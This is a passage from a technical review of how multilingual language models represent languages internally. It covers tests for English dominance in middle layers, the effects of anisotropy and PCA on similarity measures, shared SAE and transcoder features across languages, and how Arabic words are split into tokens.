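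3. Describe each language's cloud with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution. Its mean μ is the centre of the cloud, and its covariance Σ records how far the cloud spreads in each direction.
4. For each word's reduced state h, compute the posterior of every language T, which is the probability that h came from T's cloud if all nine languages were equally likely beforehand: P(T | h) = N(h; μ_T, Σ_T) / sum of N(h; μ_L, Σ_L) over all languages L. Here N is the height of a Gaussian at h.
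5. Divide the posterior of the word's own language by that of a competitor: Λ = P(own | h) / P(competitor | h).
6. Count how often Λ is below 1.

Suppose the word كتاب ("book") in an Arabic sentence has a posterior of 0.2 for Arabic and 0.5 for English, and the other seven languages share the remaining 0.3 equally. Against English, Λ = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the state fits the English cloud better than the Arabic one. Against each of the other languages, Λ is about 4.7. A researcher who pools all pairs of words and competitors would record one ratio below 1 out of eight for this word, while a researcher who keeps only the strongest competitor would count the word as foreign. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers counted in the same way.

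Shani and Basirat also give each language a dominance score, which is its average posterior probability over the words of all the other languages. If the models worked in English, English should score much higher than the rest.

### Separability and dominance

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how well the clouds separate the languages. Assign each word to the language with the highest posterior, and call that its cluster C. A common form of the measure is

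NMI = 2 · I(L; C) / (H(L) + H(C))

where H is the uncertainty about the true language L or the cluster C, and I is the amount of information they share, all in bits. With two languages of 100 words each, NMI is 1 if every word falls into its own language's cluster and 0 if the words split evenly. If 80 words of each language fall into the right cluster, I is about 0.28 bits and both uncertainties are 1 bit, so NMI is only 0.28.

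A low NMI means that the languages are hard to tell apart, but it does not show which clusters the misplaced words fell into. NMI would be zero if the words of every language were spread evenly over all the clusters, or if they all fell into the English cluster, because in either case a word's cluster would give no information about its language. Only the second case would be dominance, and *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* draws the same distinction when it applies the test to 26 Arabic varieties.

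### Where the misplaced words went

In both models, NMI was high in the first layers, dropped sharply in the middle and rose again towards the end. It was low in layers 3 to 14 of mGPT and layers 5 to 18 of BLOOM. The two languages missing from the training data followed the same pattern. More words also had ratios below 1 in these middle layers.

English received few of the misplaced words. For Arabic, the assignments over the middle layers were:

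| | Arabic | Hindi | French | Portuguese | English | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 56.2% | 18.6% | 12.8% | 6.1% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| BLOOM | 41.8% | 35.2% | 17.8% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 1.8% |

Shani and Basirat conclude that the middle layers hold a shared space and that no single language mediates the others. They describe the pull towards Hindi as slight and suggest that punctuation, tokenization or the mix of training data may explain it. But the Gaussians assigned over a third of BLOOM's Arabic words to Hindi, which is not slight. A model with so much English in its training text is unlikely to work in Hindi, so these assignments probably reflect something other than internal translation.

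Most dominance scores were around 0.1 in the middle layers, which Shani and Basirat interpret as each language dominating about 10% of the words of the others. But with nine languages, an even split of the posterior gives each one 1/9, or about 0.11, so a score of 0.1 is what one would expect if the posteriors favoured no language.

The most strongly misplaced items, with Λ below 0.1, were mainly punctuation marks and proper names. Between English and French they also included cognates and loanwords such as "club", and Shani and Basirat attribute these cases to shared spelling. Shared spelling cannot explain why mGPT placed the Arabic words و ("and") and قال ("he said") closer to English, since they share no letters with English. Many of the misplaced words from languages in Latin script are capitalized, such as the Indonesian *Sebuah* and the Spanish *Los*, so position at the start of a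 sentence may matter. Arabic news sentences often begin with و or قال.

### How a common direction makes unrelated sentences look similar

Hidden states do not spread out evenly in all directions. They crowd into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, and this distorts measures of similarity. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Take three invented sentence vectors. Their first number is the same for every sentence the model reads, and the other two depend on meaning:

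| Sentence | Vector | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic, about a letter | (10, 1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| English translation | (10, 0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| English, about oil prices | (10, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The Arabic sentence and the one about oil prices have a cosine of 100/101, or 0.99, although their vectors share only the first number, 10. The Arabic sentence and its translation have a cosine of 0.9996, which is barely higher. Centring subtracts the average vector of a large collection of sentences, here (10, 0, 0). This makes the first number zero for every sentence, so the table omits it. After centring, the cosine of the unrelated pair falls to 0, while the translation pair still has a cosine of 0.97.

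Real models show the same effect. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a study of questions that mix languages, reports high cosines between unrelated questions in every model it covers, and above 0.90 in several Qwen models. To correct for this, it estimates the average cosine μ of unrelated questions for each model and layer, and replaces the raw cosine with (cos − μ) / (1 − μ). With μ = 0.99, the translation pair above gets a corrected score of 0.96 and the unrelated pair gets 0.

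Researchers also have to choose which average to subtract. Subtracting one average for all languages preserves the distance between the Arabic and English groups of hidden states. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), a study of bilingual models, subtracts each language's own average, which removes that distance. This suits a comparison of meaning across languages, but a test for a dominant language has to measure that distance.

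### Four measures on the same 21 models

Researchers had developed most measures of sharing between languages separately, on one or two model families at a time. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compared four of these measures on 21 base models from the BLOOM, OPT, XGLM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. It used 1,012 parallel sentences in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. It did not test the logit lens or the tuned lens.

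The four measures are:

- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole patterns of similarity. If two sentences are close together in Arabic, CKA measures whether their translations are also close together in English. With the sentence vectors of two languages as the rows of the matrices X and Y, each column centred, it is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).
- Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) takes each of the d numbers in a hidden state separately. It correlates that number's values on Arabic sentences with its values on their English translations, ignores the sign, and averages over all d numbers.
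- The foreign share, which Holmström and colleagues write as λ, adapts the test of Shani and Basirat. It is the share of tokens for which some other language has a higher posterior than the token's own.
- Interlingual local overlap (ILO) finds the five nearest neighbours of each token by cosine, using the full hidden state and 10,000 tokens per language.

ILO is the harmonic mean of two fractions, averaged over languages. The first, the bridge score, is the share of a language's tokens that have at least three other languages among their five neighbours. An Arabic token with two French neighbours and one each from English, Spanish and Arabic would count. The second, reachability, is the share of the other languages that appear as a neighbour of at least one of the language's tokens. If 30% of Arabic tokens meet the bridge criterion and all nine other languages appear as neighbours, the score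 for Arabic is 2 × 0.3 × 1 / 1.3, or 0.46.

As a check on the measures, Holmström and colleagues trained each model on English examples of five tasks, including reading comprehension and topic classification, and tested it in the other languages. A model whose languages share representations should transfer more of what it learned in English. They do not treat this transfer score as the true amount of sharing, because transfer also depends on the task format and on how much of each language was in the model's training data.

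| Model | Foreign share | ILO | CKA | ANC | Transfer | PCA directions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 2 |

The measures differ most on XGLM, which was trained on 30 languages. It has the same foreign share as OPT, which was trained almost entirely on English text, but its ILO is slightly higher than BLOOM's. Its transfer score is also much closer to BLOOM's than to OPT's. CKA scores barely differ between the models, and Qwen3-8B's is only slightly higher than OPT's.

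### What PCA throws away

The last column of the table explains most of the disagreement. In BLOOM models with at least a billion parameters, in Qwen3 and in SmolLM3, two directions, the minimum the procedure allows, were enough to cover 98% of the variance at the layer with the highest foreign share. For Qwen3-8B, this means the Gaussians used only two of 4,096 dimensions.

PCA can discard the difference between two languages before anyone fits a Gaussian. Suppose a layer has 2,048 dimensions, with a variance of 1,000 in one direction, 100 in another and 0.01 in each of the others. The total is about 1,120, and the first two directions account for 98.2% of it. If PCA keeps only those two, it drops any difference between Arabic and English in the small directions, even if they differ in a few hundred of them. Centring does not help, because PCA already subtracts the mean.

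To find where hidden states encode language, Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language of a hidden state. At layers with a high foreign share, probes did no better than chance on the directions PCA kept, but were 96 to 99% accurate on the directions it discarded. Probes on the full hidden state were at least 96% accurate at every layer of every model. The middle layers can therefore share a space across languages and still encode which language is being processed.

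The highest foreign shares are also close to chance. With ten languages and equal numbers of tokens, a random guess would be wrong 90% of the time, and Qwen3-8B's foreign share is 0.90. That score reflects a lack of information in the two remaining directions rather than the closeness of the languages. XGLM's variance, by contrast, is spread over more than a thousand directions, so its clouds stay separable and the foreign share misses the mixing that ILO detects.

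This weakens the evidence against a dominant language. The 21 models include the BLOOM model that Shani and Basirat used, and at layer 11 two of its 2,048 directions account for 98% of the variance. When a projection removes most of the information about language, the posteriors even out whether or not English has a special role in the discarded directions. Some information survived in the original experiment, since Shani and Basirat's Gaussians still assigned 41% to 84% of BLOOM's words to the right language, compared with 11% for guessing. Their test could detect a strong pull towards English along the main directions, and they found none, but it could easily miss a pull along other directions.

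Anisotropy probably affects CKA because CKA gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance. Holmström and colleagues say instead that the common direction of the cone inflates CKA, but their formula centres every column first, which removes any constant shift. ANC weights every number in the hidden state equally, and correlation subtracts each number's mean.

### Which measures held up

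Holmström and colleagues ranked the 21 models by each measure and compared each ranking with the ranking by transfer score. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings are identical.

| Measure | Rank correlation with transfer | Tasks with a significant link | Link holds within model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 5 of 5 | yes |
| ANC | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | no |
| Foreign share | 0.52 | 2 of 5 | no |
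| CKA | 0.14 | 0 of 5 | no |

Adjusting for model size barely changed the results for ILO and ANC. The last column shows a stricter check. Qwen3 models score higher than OPT models on many things, so a measure could correlate with transfer scores just because it differs between families. The researchers shuffled the transfer scores within each family 10,000 times, and only ILO's correlation was clearly stronger than chance. But ILO did not correctly rank the five XGLM models, with a correlation of −0.10 among them. Without the OPT family, its overall correlation fell to 0.78.

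ILO was also the measure they could most directly show was little affected by anisotropy. Subtracting the common average before searching for neighbours changed a model's peak score by at most 0.010. A version of ILO that uses one averaged vector per sentence predicted transfer slightly better, at 0.93, but the same subtraction changed its scores by up to 0.127. Holmström and colleagues therefore recommend ILO on individual tokens and place ANC in a second tier. They advise reporting any such score together with the average cosine of random pairs and the number of PCA directions needed for 98% of the variance.

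Checkpoints saved during training show why ILO is useful as a second measure. In BLOOM-1.1B, the foreign share jumped from 0.13 to 0.79 between 10,000 and 100,000 training steps. This could mean either that the languages had merged or that the variance had collapsed into two directions. ILO also rose, though more gradually, so at least part of the change was real mixing.

The ranking of the measures may not hold for languages with little training data, because the ten languages compared are all fairly well represented. The comparison treats Arabic as a single language, without its dialects. ILO treats neighbours from every language alike, so it can show that Arabic tokens mix with those of other languages but not that English is dominant.

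Like probes, the four measures cannot show that a model uses what its languages share. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* therefore adds an ablation to its geometric comparison. The ablation removes the directions that encode the answer in one language from the hidden states of the other.

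## Features and circuits that languages share

In 2020, Chi, Hewitt and Manning found that multilingual BERT, an early model that fills in hidden words, represents some grammatical relations similarly across languages. Two years later, Stanczak and colleagues found that probes for the same grammatical concept in different languages relied on the same neurons in multilingual BERT and a similar model, XLM-R.

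Testing whether a model uses such shared neurons is hard, because changing one usually affects unrelated concepts too. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks instead for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that languages share.

### Number, gender and tense

Brinkmann and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, and the more multilingual Aya-23-8B. Their test sentences covered all 23 of Aya-23's languages, including Arabic, and came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in which linguists have labelled the grammatical properties of every word.

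For each language and concept, such as the plural in Arabic, the researchers trained a probe at layer 16, halfway through the model. Its input was the sum of the hidden states of all tokens in a sentence. They also trained an SAE for each model at the same layer, then estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to the probe's score. The method, attribution patching, is a fast approximation of activation patching:

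effect ≈ (slope of the score with respect to the feature) × (change in the feature's activation)

Suppose a feature for plural nouns has an activation of 3 in one sentence and 0 in a comparison sentence, and the probe's score rises by 0.5 for every unit of activation. Replacing the 3 with 0 would then lower the score by about 1.5. This approximation estimates the effects of all features at once, while activation patching requires a separate run for each feature.

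The researchers kept the 32 features with the largest effects for each language and measured the overlap between lists by intersection over union, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap reached 50% for some concepts, meaning that two languages shared about 21 of their 32 features. Feature 22860 was on the lists of all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. Overlap was higher for concepts that more languages have, such as grammatical number, and was about as high in Llama-3 as in Aya-23.

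Lists for different concepts had only 13.9% of their shared features in common on average, which suggests that few features are on the lists simply because they are active on any text. The overlap was much higher for singular and masculine, at 40.6%, but many languages mark these two with a single ending or pronoun.

Brinkmann and colleagues then removed every feature that was on the lists of at least two languages, which reduced the probes' average accuracy for Llama-3 to 61%. They describe this as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced accuracy to 64%. A small group of features common to many languages therefore carried most of the information that the probes used.

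The probes read the same layer as the SAE, so this test doesn't involve the model's later layers. It identifies the features that the probes depend on, but the model may depend on others. A translation experiment gives better evidence about the model itself. While Llama-3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish, the researchers set one shared feature per concept to an artificial value. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, and rarely changed anything else. But a single feature was too weak for some concepts, and the researchers had to tune the value for each concept and language. The values were often higher than any the model produces on its own, and the output sometimes collapsed. Some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the translation.

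The translation experiment did not include Arabic, and the SAEs learned their features from 250 million tokens of mostly English text. Arabic has a dual form for exactly two of something, as in كتابان (*kitābān*, "two books"), and the SAEs may have no feature for it. They probably have too few features for grammar that English lacks, which could make languages look more alike than they are.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

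An SAE at layer 16 can show that a plural feature is active there, but not which earlier features activated it or how it affects the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced the cross-layer transcoder and the attribution graph to trace these connections.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) imitates the feed-forward parts of all layers together. Each of its features reads the hidden state at one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. The equations here follow Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, who used the method on models that include Arabic. If hᵢ is the vector that enters the feed-forward part of layer i, the activations of that layer's features are

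fᵢ = ReLU(Aᵢhᵢ + bᵢ)

The CLT's estimate of what the feed-forward part of layer k adds to the residual stream is

m̂ₖ = D₁ₖf₁ + D₂ₖf₂ + … + Dₖₖfₖ + cₖ

The matrix D₁ₖ contains the vectors that the features of layer 1 write to layer k, D₂ₖ contains those of layer 2, and so on. If a concept becomes active in layer 5 and the next ten layers keep strengthening it, separate dictionaries for each layer might each contain a near-copy of the same feature. A CLT can describe the whole sequence with a single feature.

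Training minimises the sum of three terms:

- The reconstruction error, ‖m̂ₖ − mₖ‖² added up over all layers, where mₖ is the true output of the feed-forward part.
- A sparsity penalty, λ · tanh(C · f · ‖D‖) added up over all features, where f is a feature's activation and ‖D‖ is the length of the vectors it writes. Since tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, this term roughly counts the active features. The penalty in the basic SAE keeps growing as activations get larger.
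- A small penalty for features that never activate.

To draw an attribution graph for one prompt, researchers replace the feed-forward parts with the CLT. They keep the attention weights from the original run, and add an error term wherever the CLT's output differs from the true one. With these quantities fixed, the effect of one feature on a later one is a plain sum of products. For example, suppose a feature in layer 3 writes the vector (2, 0) to layer 3 and (1, 1) to layer 4, and a feature in layer 5 reads the stream with the weights (0.5, 1). If the vectors reach layer 5 unchanged, the effect is (2 × 0.5 + 0 × 1) + (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) = 2.5. In a real model, attention also copies part of each vector to other tokens, and a matrix J accounts for this:

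effect = sum over layers s of (vector written to s) · Jₛ · (reading weights of the later feature)

These effects are the edges of a graph that runs from the input tokens through the features to the predicted word. Researchers then remove the minor nodes. Harrasse and colleagues, for example, keep the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the final logit. Researchers usually group the remaining features by hand and label each group, for example as "antonym".

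The graph describes the CLT, which is an imperfect copy of the model, so researchers test the graph by changing the same features in the model itself. The graph also takes attention weights as given, so it cannot show why a head attends to a particular word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among these successes.

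### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. One of their case studies compares three prompts with the same meaning in English, French and Chinese. The English prompt is *The opposite of "small" is "*, and the model has to supply the next word. The French and Chinese answers are *grand* and 大.

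The graphs for the three prompts have a similar structure:

1. At "small", *petit* or 小, features for small size become active in the early layers. In French, the model first has to put together the word *contraire* ("opposite") from several tokens.
2. At the last quotation mark, features for antonyms become active in the middle layers. They affect where attention heads attend, and features that promote words for "large" become active.
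3. Other features at the same quotation mark indicate the language. Some respond to opening quotation marks in French text, for instance, and others to the beginnings of French documents.
4. Near the output, the features for "large" and those for the language together activate a feature for a particular word, such as 大 in Chinese.

The three languages mostly share the features in the first two steps. The language features differ but have the same role in each graph. Because the graph holds attention fixed, it does not explain how the antonym features turn "small" into "large". Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a concrete counterexample to their method.

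They tested the account by replacing one group of features at a time in the model:

| Part replaced | Features removed | Features added | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | antonym | synonym, from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | small size | heat, from an English prompt | the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | early features for the prompt's language | the same kind of features for another language | the opposite of "small" in the new language |

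The first two swaps are the best evidence for shared computation, because features taken from an English prompt led to correct French and Chinese answers. However, the synonym features changed the answer only when they were set to about four times their normal activation in all three languages, and the researchers used six times for the experiment.

Some features in the shared groups were active in all three languages but mattered much more in some than in others. Of the 27 features in these groups, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning.

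English also had a special role in the model's output. The shared features for "large" often had stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. Words in other languages depended more on features for a specific word in a specific language. The English quotation-mark features worked mainly by suppressing features that would have suppressed the English answer. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model has a multilingual representation with English as the default output. This could explain many of the English words that the logit lens shows in middle layers. The lens skips the language-specific features near the end of the model, so a shared feature with stronger connections to English would appear as an English word.

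### Model size, length of text and type of task

To measure sharing beyond a single question, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. At each layer, they recorded the set of features active anywhere in a paragraph and the set active anywhere in its translation, then calculated the intersection over union of the two sets. They used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline. Overlap was low at the beginning and end of the model and higher in the middle.

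The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers. The increase was especially large for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, pairs that do not share a script. A similar increase is plausible for English and Arabic, but the experiment did not include Arabic. It also compared only two models, so it cannot show how sharing grows over a range of sizes.

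Overlap also depends on text length. Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) that English and French texts share more features when the samples are longer. They considered two explanations. Longer texts might simply activate more features by accident, along with more features unrelated to meaning, such as those for position in the text. Or the model might build a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text.

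To decide between the two explanations, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first and last sentences of English paragraphs with those of their French translations. Since first and last sentences are about equally long, accidental activations should affect both to the same degree. The last sentences shared more features with their translations than the first sentences did. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences shared fewer features than the first. Both results favour the second explanation, although Jermyn and Gurnee present them as preliminary. Studies that use short prompts may therefore underestimate how much languages share.

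A later article on Anthropic's research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes features shared between forms of text other than human languages. These features respond to the same object in pictures made of keyboard characters and in SVG, a code for drawing images, and they appear in models from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A circle in SVG code activated a feature for eyes only when the circle was part of a face. Models may therefore form shared features wherever different strings of text have the same meaning, as they do in translation.

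How many neurons languages share also depends on the type of task. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons, mainly in the 7-billion-parameter model BLOOMZ, using ten languages that did not include Arabic. For each question, they sorted neurons by whether each was active at the last token in all ten translations, some, one or none. Many more neurons were active in all ten languages when the model judged whether one sentence follows from another than when it answered questions about facts. Almost no neuron stayed in the same category for every question in a task. In the upper layers, German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French, so sharing did not simply depend on how closely languages are related.

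Switching off the neurons that were active in all ten languages reduced performance by up to 91.6%. But these neurons also contributed most to the output overall, so removing them would probably damage the model even if languages didn't share them. The changing categories may also partly reflect the mixed roles of single neurons.

### Five languages and different amounts of English

Comparisons between models such as Llama-2 and LLM-jp cannot isolate the effect of English training data, because the models also differ in developer, tokenizer and amount of training text. Harrasse and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese.

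Their main models are GPT-2-style, with 12 layers and 177.6 million parameters, and were trained on about 3.55 billion tokens of web text. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the training data, depending on the model, and the other four languages split the rest equally, so Arabic's share ranged from 2.5% (about 89 million tokens) to 20% (about 710 million). All the models used the same tokenizer, trained on equal amounts of the five languages. The researchers also trained smaller models, with 4 layers and 68.5 million parameters, on simple children's stories translated into all five languages.

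The researchers trained the CLTs on equal amounts of activations from each language, even when the model itself had been trained mostly on English. The CLTs are therefore more likely to learn features for Arabic than Brinkmann and colleagues' SAEs, which were trained mostly on English. For the 12-layer models, each layer of the CLT has 24,576 features.

To measure how multilingual a feature is, Harrasse and colleagues took the 100 text sequences on which it was most active and counted how many came from each language. If p is the share of a language in this count, the score is

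H = −(sum of p · log p over the five languages) / log 5

Dividing by log 5 puts the score between 0 and 1. Three invented features show how it works:

| Feature | English | French | German | Arabic | Chinese | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and post | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Words in Latin script | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Arabic text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 96 | 1 | 0.14 |

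For the Arabic feature, the sum before division is −(0.96 × log 0.96 + 4 × 0.01 × log 0.01), or about 0.22 with natural logarithms. Dividing by log 5, which is 1.61, gives 0.14.

The Latin-script feature scores 0.68 although it is never active on Arabic. A feature used equally by every language except Arabic would score 0.86. A high average in a layer therefore shows that several languages share features there, but not that Arabic is one of them.

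The researchers averaged the scores in each layer, weighting each feature by how often it is active. Suppose a layer contained only the first and last features in the table. If the feature for post were active on 2% of all tokens and the Arabic feature on 90% of Arabic tokens, the Arabic feature would be active on 18% of a balanced sample. The weighted average would be (2 × 1.00 + 18 × 0.14) / 20, or about 0.23, while the plain average would be 0.57. A few very frequent language features can therefore lower a layer's score even if all its shared features remain.

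In the 12-layer models, the score was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English. This curve is an upside-down U, although the paper calls it U-shaped. Scores are low at the start because many features in the first layers respond to a single token, and most tokens occur mainly in one language. Near the output, Harrasse and colleagues found a few features that were active on 50 to 100% of the tokens in their language. The weighting gives these features a large influence on the score, so the fall does not necessarily mean that shared features disappear.

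Attribution graphs gave more direct evidence that Arabic shares features with other languages. The researchers traced prompts such as "I prefer drinking tea to drinking" and "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four". When the missing word was a content word, the middle layers contained groups of features that all five languages used, even in the model trained on 90% English data. For grammatical words, such as the "of" that follows "It was a piece", the models relied mostly on features for one language. This agrees with Schut and colleagues' finding that prepositions and articles rarely pass through English words. However, the researchers traced only a few prompts and grouped the features by hand.

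The scores also come from sequences of only 16 tokens. If the results of Jermyn and Gurnee apply to these models, longer texts would show more sharing. The low scores in the early layers may not hold for all models, since a study of Google's Gemma-2-2B found that its early layers were mostly shared across languages.

### Does sharing come from the architecture or the data?

Harrasse and colleagues also trained a 12-layer model without English, on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Its scores rose and fell in the same way, peaking in layers 5 and 6. They conclude that the shared space is "a fundamental architectural property" and does not result from the dominance of English.

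The experiment supports the part of this claim about English. A model trained without English cannot use it as a pivot, so languages can come to share features without pivoting through English. This complements Zhong and colleagues' results on LLM-jp, which had Japanese as its main latent language, but half of its training data was still English.

The claim about architecture is weaker because all the 12-layer models have the same architecture, so comparing them cannot show what it contributes. They also share a training objective and a tokenizer, and their texts in different languages describe the same world. Any of these could lead a model to reuse features across languages.

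Only the 4-layer models have a different architecture, and their scores are similar in every layer instead of following the curve. Harrasse and colleagues infer that a model needs a minimum size for the pattern to appear. That may be right, but the 4-layer models also had fewer parameters, less training text and a different kind of text. Features could also be equally multilingual in every layer, so a flat curve does not mean that nothing is shared. Testing the effect of depth would require training models with 4, 8 and 12 layers on the same data, with about the same number of parameters.

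The paper also reports that the mix of languages in the training data affects this overlap. Features specific to other languages overlapped with those specific to English by about 77% when English made up 20% of the training text, and by 84% when it made up 90%. At 20% English, the other languages overlapped more with each other than with English, at 89% on average, but this difference almost disappeared at 90% English. Harrasse and colleagues write that the shared space is "partly driven by training data composition", with English as a point of convergence.

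Both statements could be true if the architecture makes sharing possible and the data determine how much of it involves English. The reported overlap was already 77% at 20% English and rose only to 84% at 90% English. But these figures don't fit the paper's own definition, which counts a feature as specific to a language if it is active on at least 3% of tokens and at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature can be specific to two languages under this definition only if exactly half of its sequences are in each, so the overlap should be close to zero. The researchers must have calculated something other than what they describe, and until they explain it, the rise in overlap is weak evidence for either side.

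One of the attribution graphs shows a clearer sign that the training data has an effect. When the model was asked to name the opposite of "men" in Arabic, it did not use a group of features for men and women that most other languages used if its training data was 90% English, but it did if the data was 50% English. This is a single prompt, but it suggests that a model can have a shared representation and still fail to activate it in a language with little training data.

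The results may also not hold for larger models. As a check, Harrasse and colleagues trained a CLT on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which has more than five times as many parameters as their main models. The score again rose in the middle layers, but it jumped in the last layer, where the other models had low scores. The researchers attribute the jump to weakly active features caused by the way the CLT was trained. Because GPU memory was limited, this CLT also had a much smaller dictionary relative to the size of the hidden state. The check therefore supports the rise in the middle layers better than the fall at the end.

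A model of this size is still small compared with ALLaM 7B or Fanar-27B, and Harrasse and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to models with more than 10 billion parameters. Anthropic's comparison suggests that larger models share more across languages, although it used a different measure and different languages. Testing this would take a lot of computing, since training even the small models and their CLTs took thousands of GPU-hours. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs, may make it easier for other groups to repeat the work on a large Arabic model.

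## How models build Arabic words from tokens

Tokenizers often split an Arabic word into several tokens. The model must combine these in its early layers to recognise the word before it can activate a shared feature for its meaning. Researchers still disagree about how much this hinders the model and whether a better tokenizer would help.

### Why Arabic words split into more tokens

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single characters or bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges it into a new vocabulary entry. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size, so only frequent words become single tokens.

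The text used to train a tokenizer often contains little Arabic, so the tokenizer may cut Arabic words into single letters. *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) illustrates this with a word for "welcome". Arabic letters also take two bytes each, while English letters take one, so a tokenizer that works on bytes uses up merges to form Arabic letters. *Fanar* (2025), the report on the first Fanar model, describes this problem.

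*AraBERT* (2020) points out that because the Arabic article *al-* attaches to the noun, a vocabulary needs separate entries for *kitāb* ("book") and *al-kitāb* ("the book"). Other prefixes and suffixes multiply the forms further. *YallaMorph* (Reda, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 36,101 Arabic dictionary words could have up to 3.6 million inflected forms, or 4.4 billion with attached words. Most of these forms are too rare to have their own vocabulary entries.

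Spelling also affects how many tokens a word is split into. Kashirskiy, Lipinski and Makarov (2025), in *AraToken*, trained tokenizers on Arabic alone and measured their fertility, the average number of tokens per word. With BPE, fertility was 1.42 with the optional vowel marks and 1.35 without them. It fell to 1.24 when they also merged variant spellings of the letter alif and standardised digits and punctuation. But this last version's vocabulary was almost twice as large, which probably explains part of the improvement.

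Published examples show where the cuts can fall:

| Word | Meaningful parts | Tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| الكنديون, "the Canadians" | *al* + *kanadiyy* + *ūn* | الكن + ديون | *BPE and CharCNNs for Translation of Morphology* (2018) |
| الرحمن, "the Merciful" | *al* + *raḥmān* | الرح + من | *Fanar* |
| الرادار, "the radar" | *al* + *rādār* | الر + اد + ار | Harrasse and colleagues |
| تفقد, "inspect" | root f-q-d in a pattern with *ta-* | تف + قد | Harrasse and colleagues |

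Some of these tokens are also words with unrelated meanings. ديون can mean "debts", من can mean "from" or "who", and قد is a common particle used with verbs. Later layers have to override the wrong meaning. The translation system that split "the Canadians" this way could no longer translate the word.

### Word structure in Arabic encoder models

*Interpreting Arabic Transformer Models* (Abdelali, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) is the first analysis of layers and neurons in Arabic transformers. It covers nine encoder models, in which each token can attend to the tokens both before and after it. Five are Arabic versions of BERT (AraBERT, ArabicBERT, CAMeLBERT, MARBERT and QARiB), two are Arabic versions of the related designs ALBERT and ELECTRA, and two are the multilingual models mBERT and XLM.

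The researchers trained linear probes for three tagging tasks. When a word had several tokens, they averaged the hidden states.

| Task | Text | Labels | Accuracy with all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech in MSA | 515,000 tokens of news | 42 | 94–96% |
| Part of speech in dialects | 1,400 tweets in four dialects | 22 | 74–83% |
| Dialect identification | over 11,000 sentences mixing MSA and Egyptian | 8 | 86–93% |

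A probe can score well by memorising individual words. To check for this, the researchers also ran control tasks with arbitrary labels. The probes were 21 to 58 percentage points more accurate on the real labels, so memorisation does not explain the results.

Abdelali and colleagues conclude that models learn word structure in the lower and middle layers. For MSA, most models gave the best results in the middle layers. Probes for dialect identification did much worse on the embeddings than on later layers, and dialect information remained available up to the last layer. This makes sense because a word's dialect can depend on its sentence. For example, حاجة means "need" in MSA but "thing" in Egyptian Arabic. Models trained only on MSA did worse on both dialect tasks, even though MSA shares a large vocabulary with the dialects.

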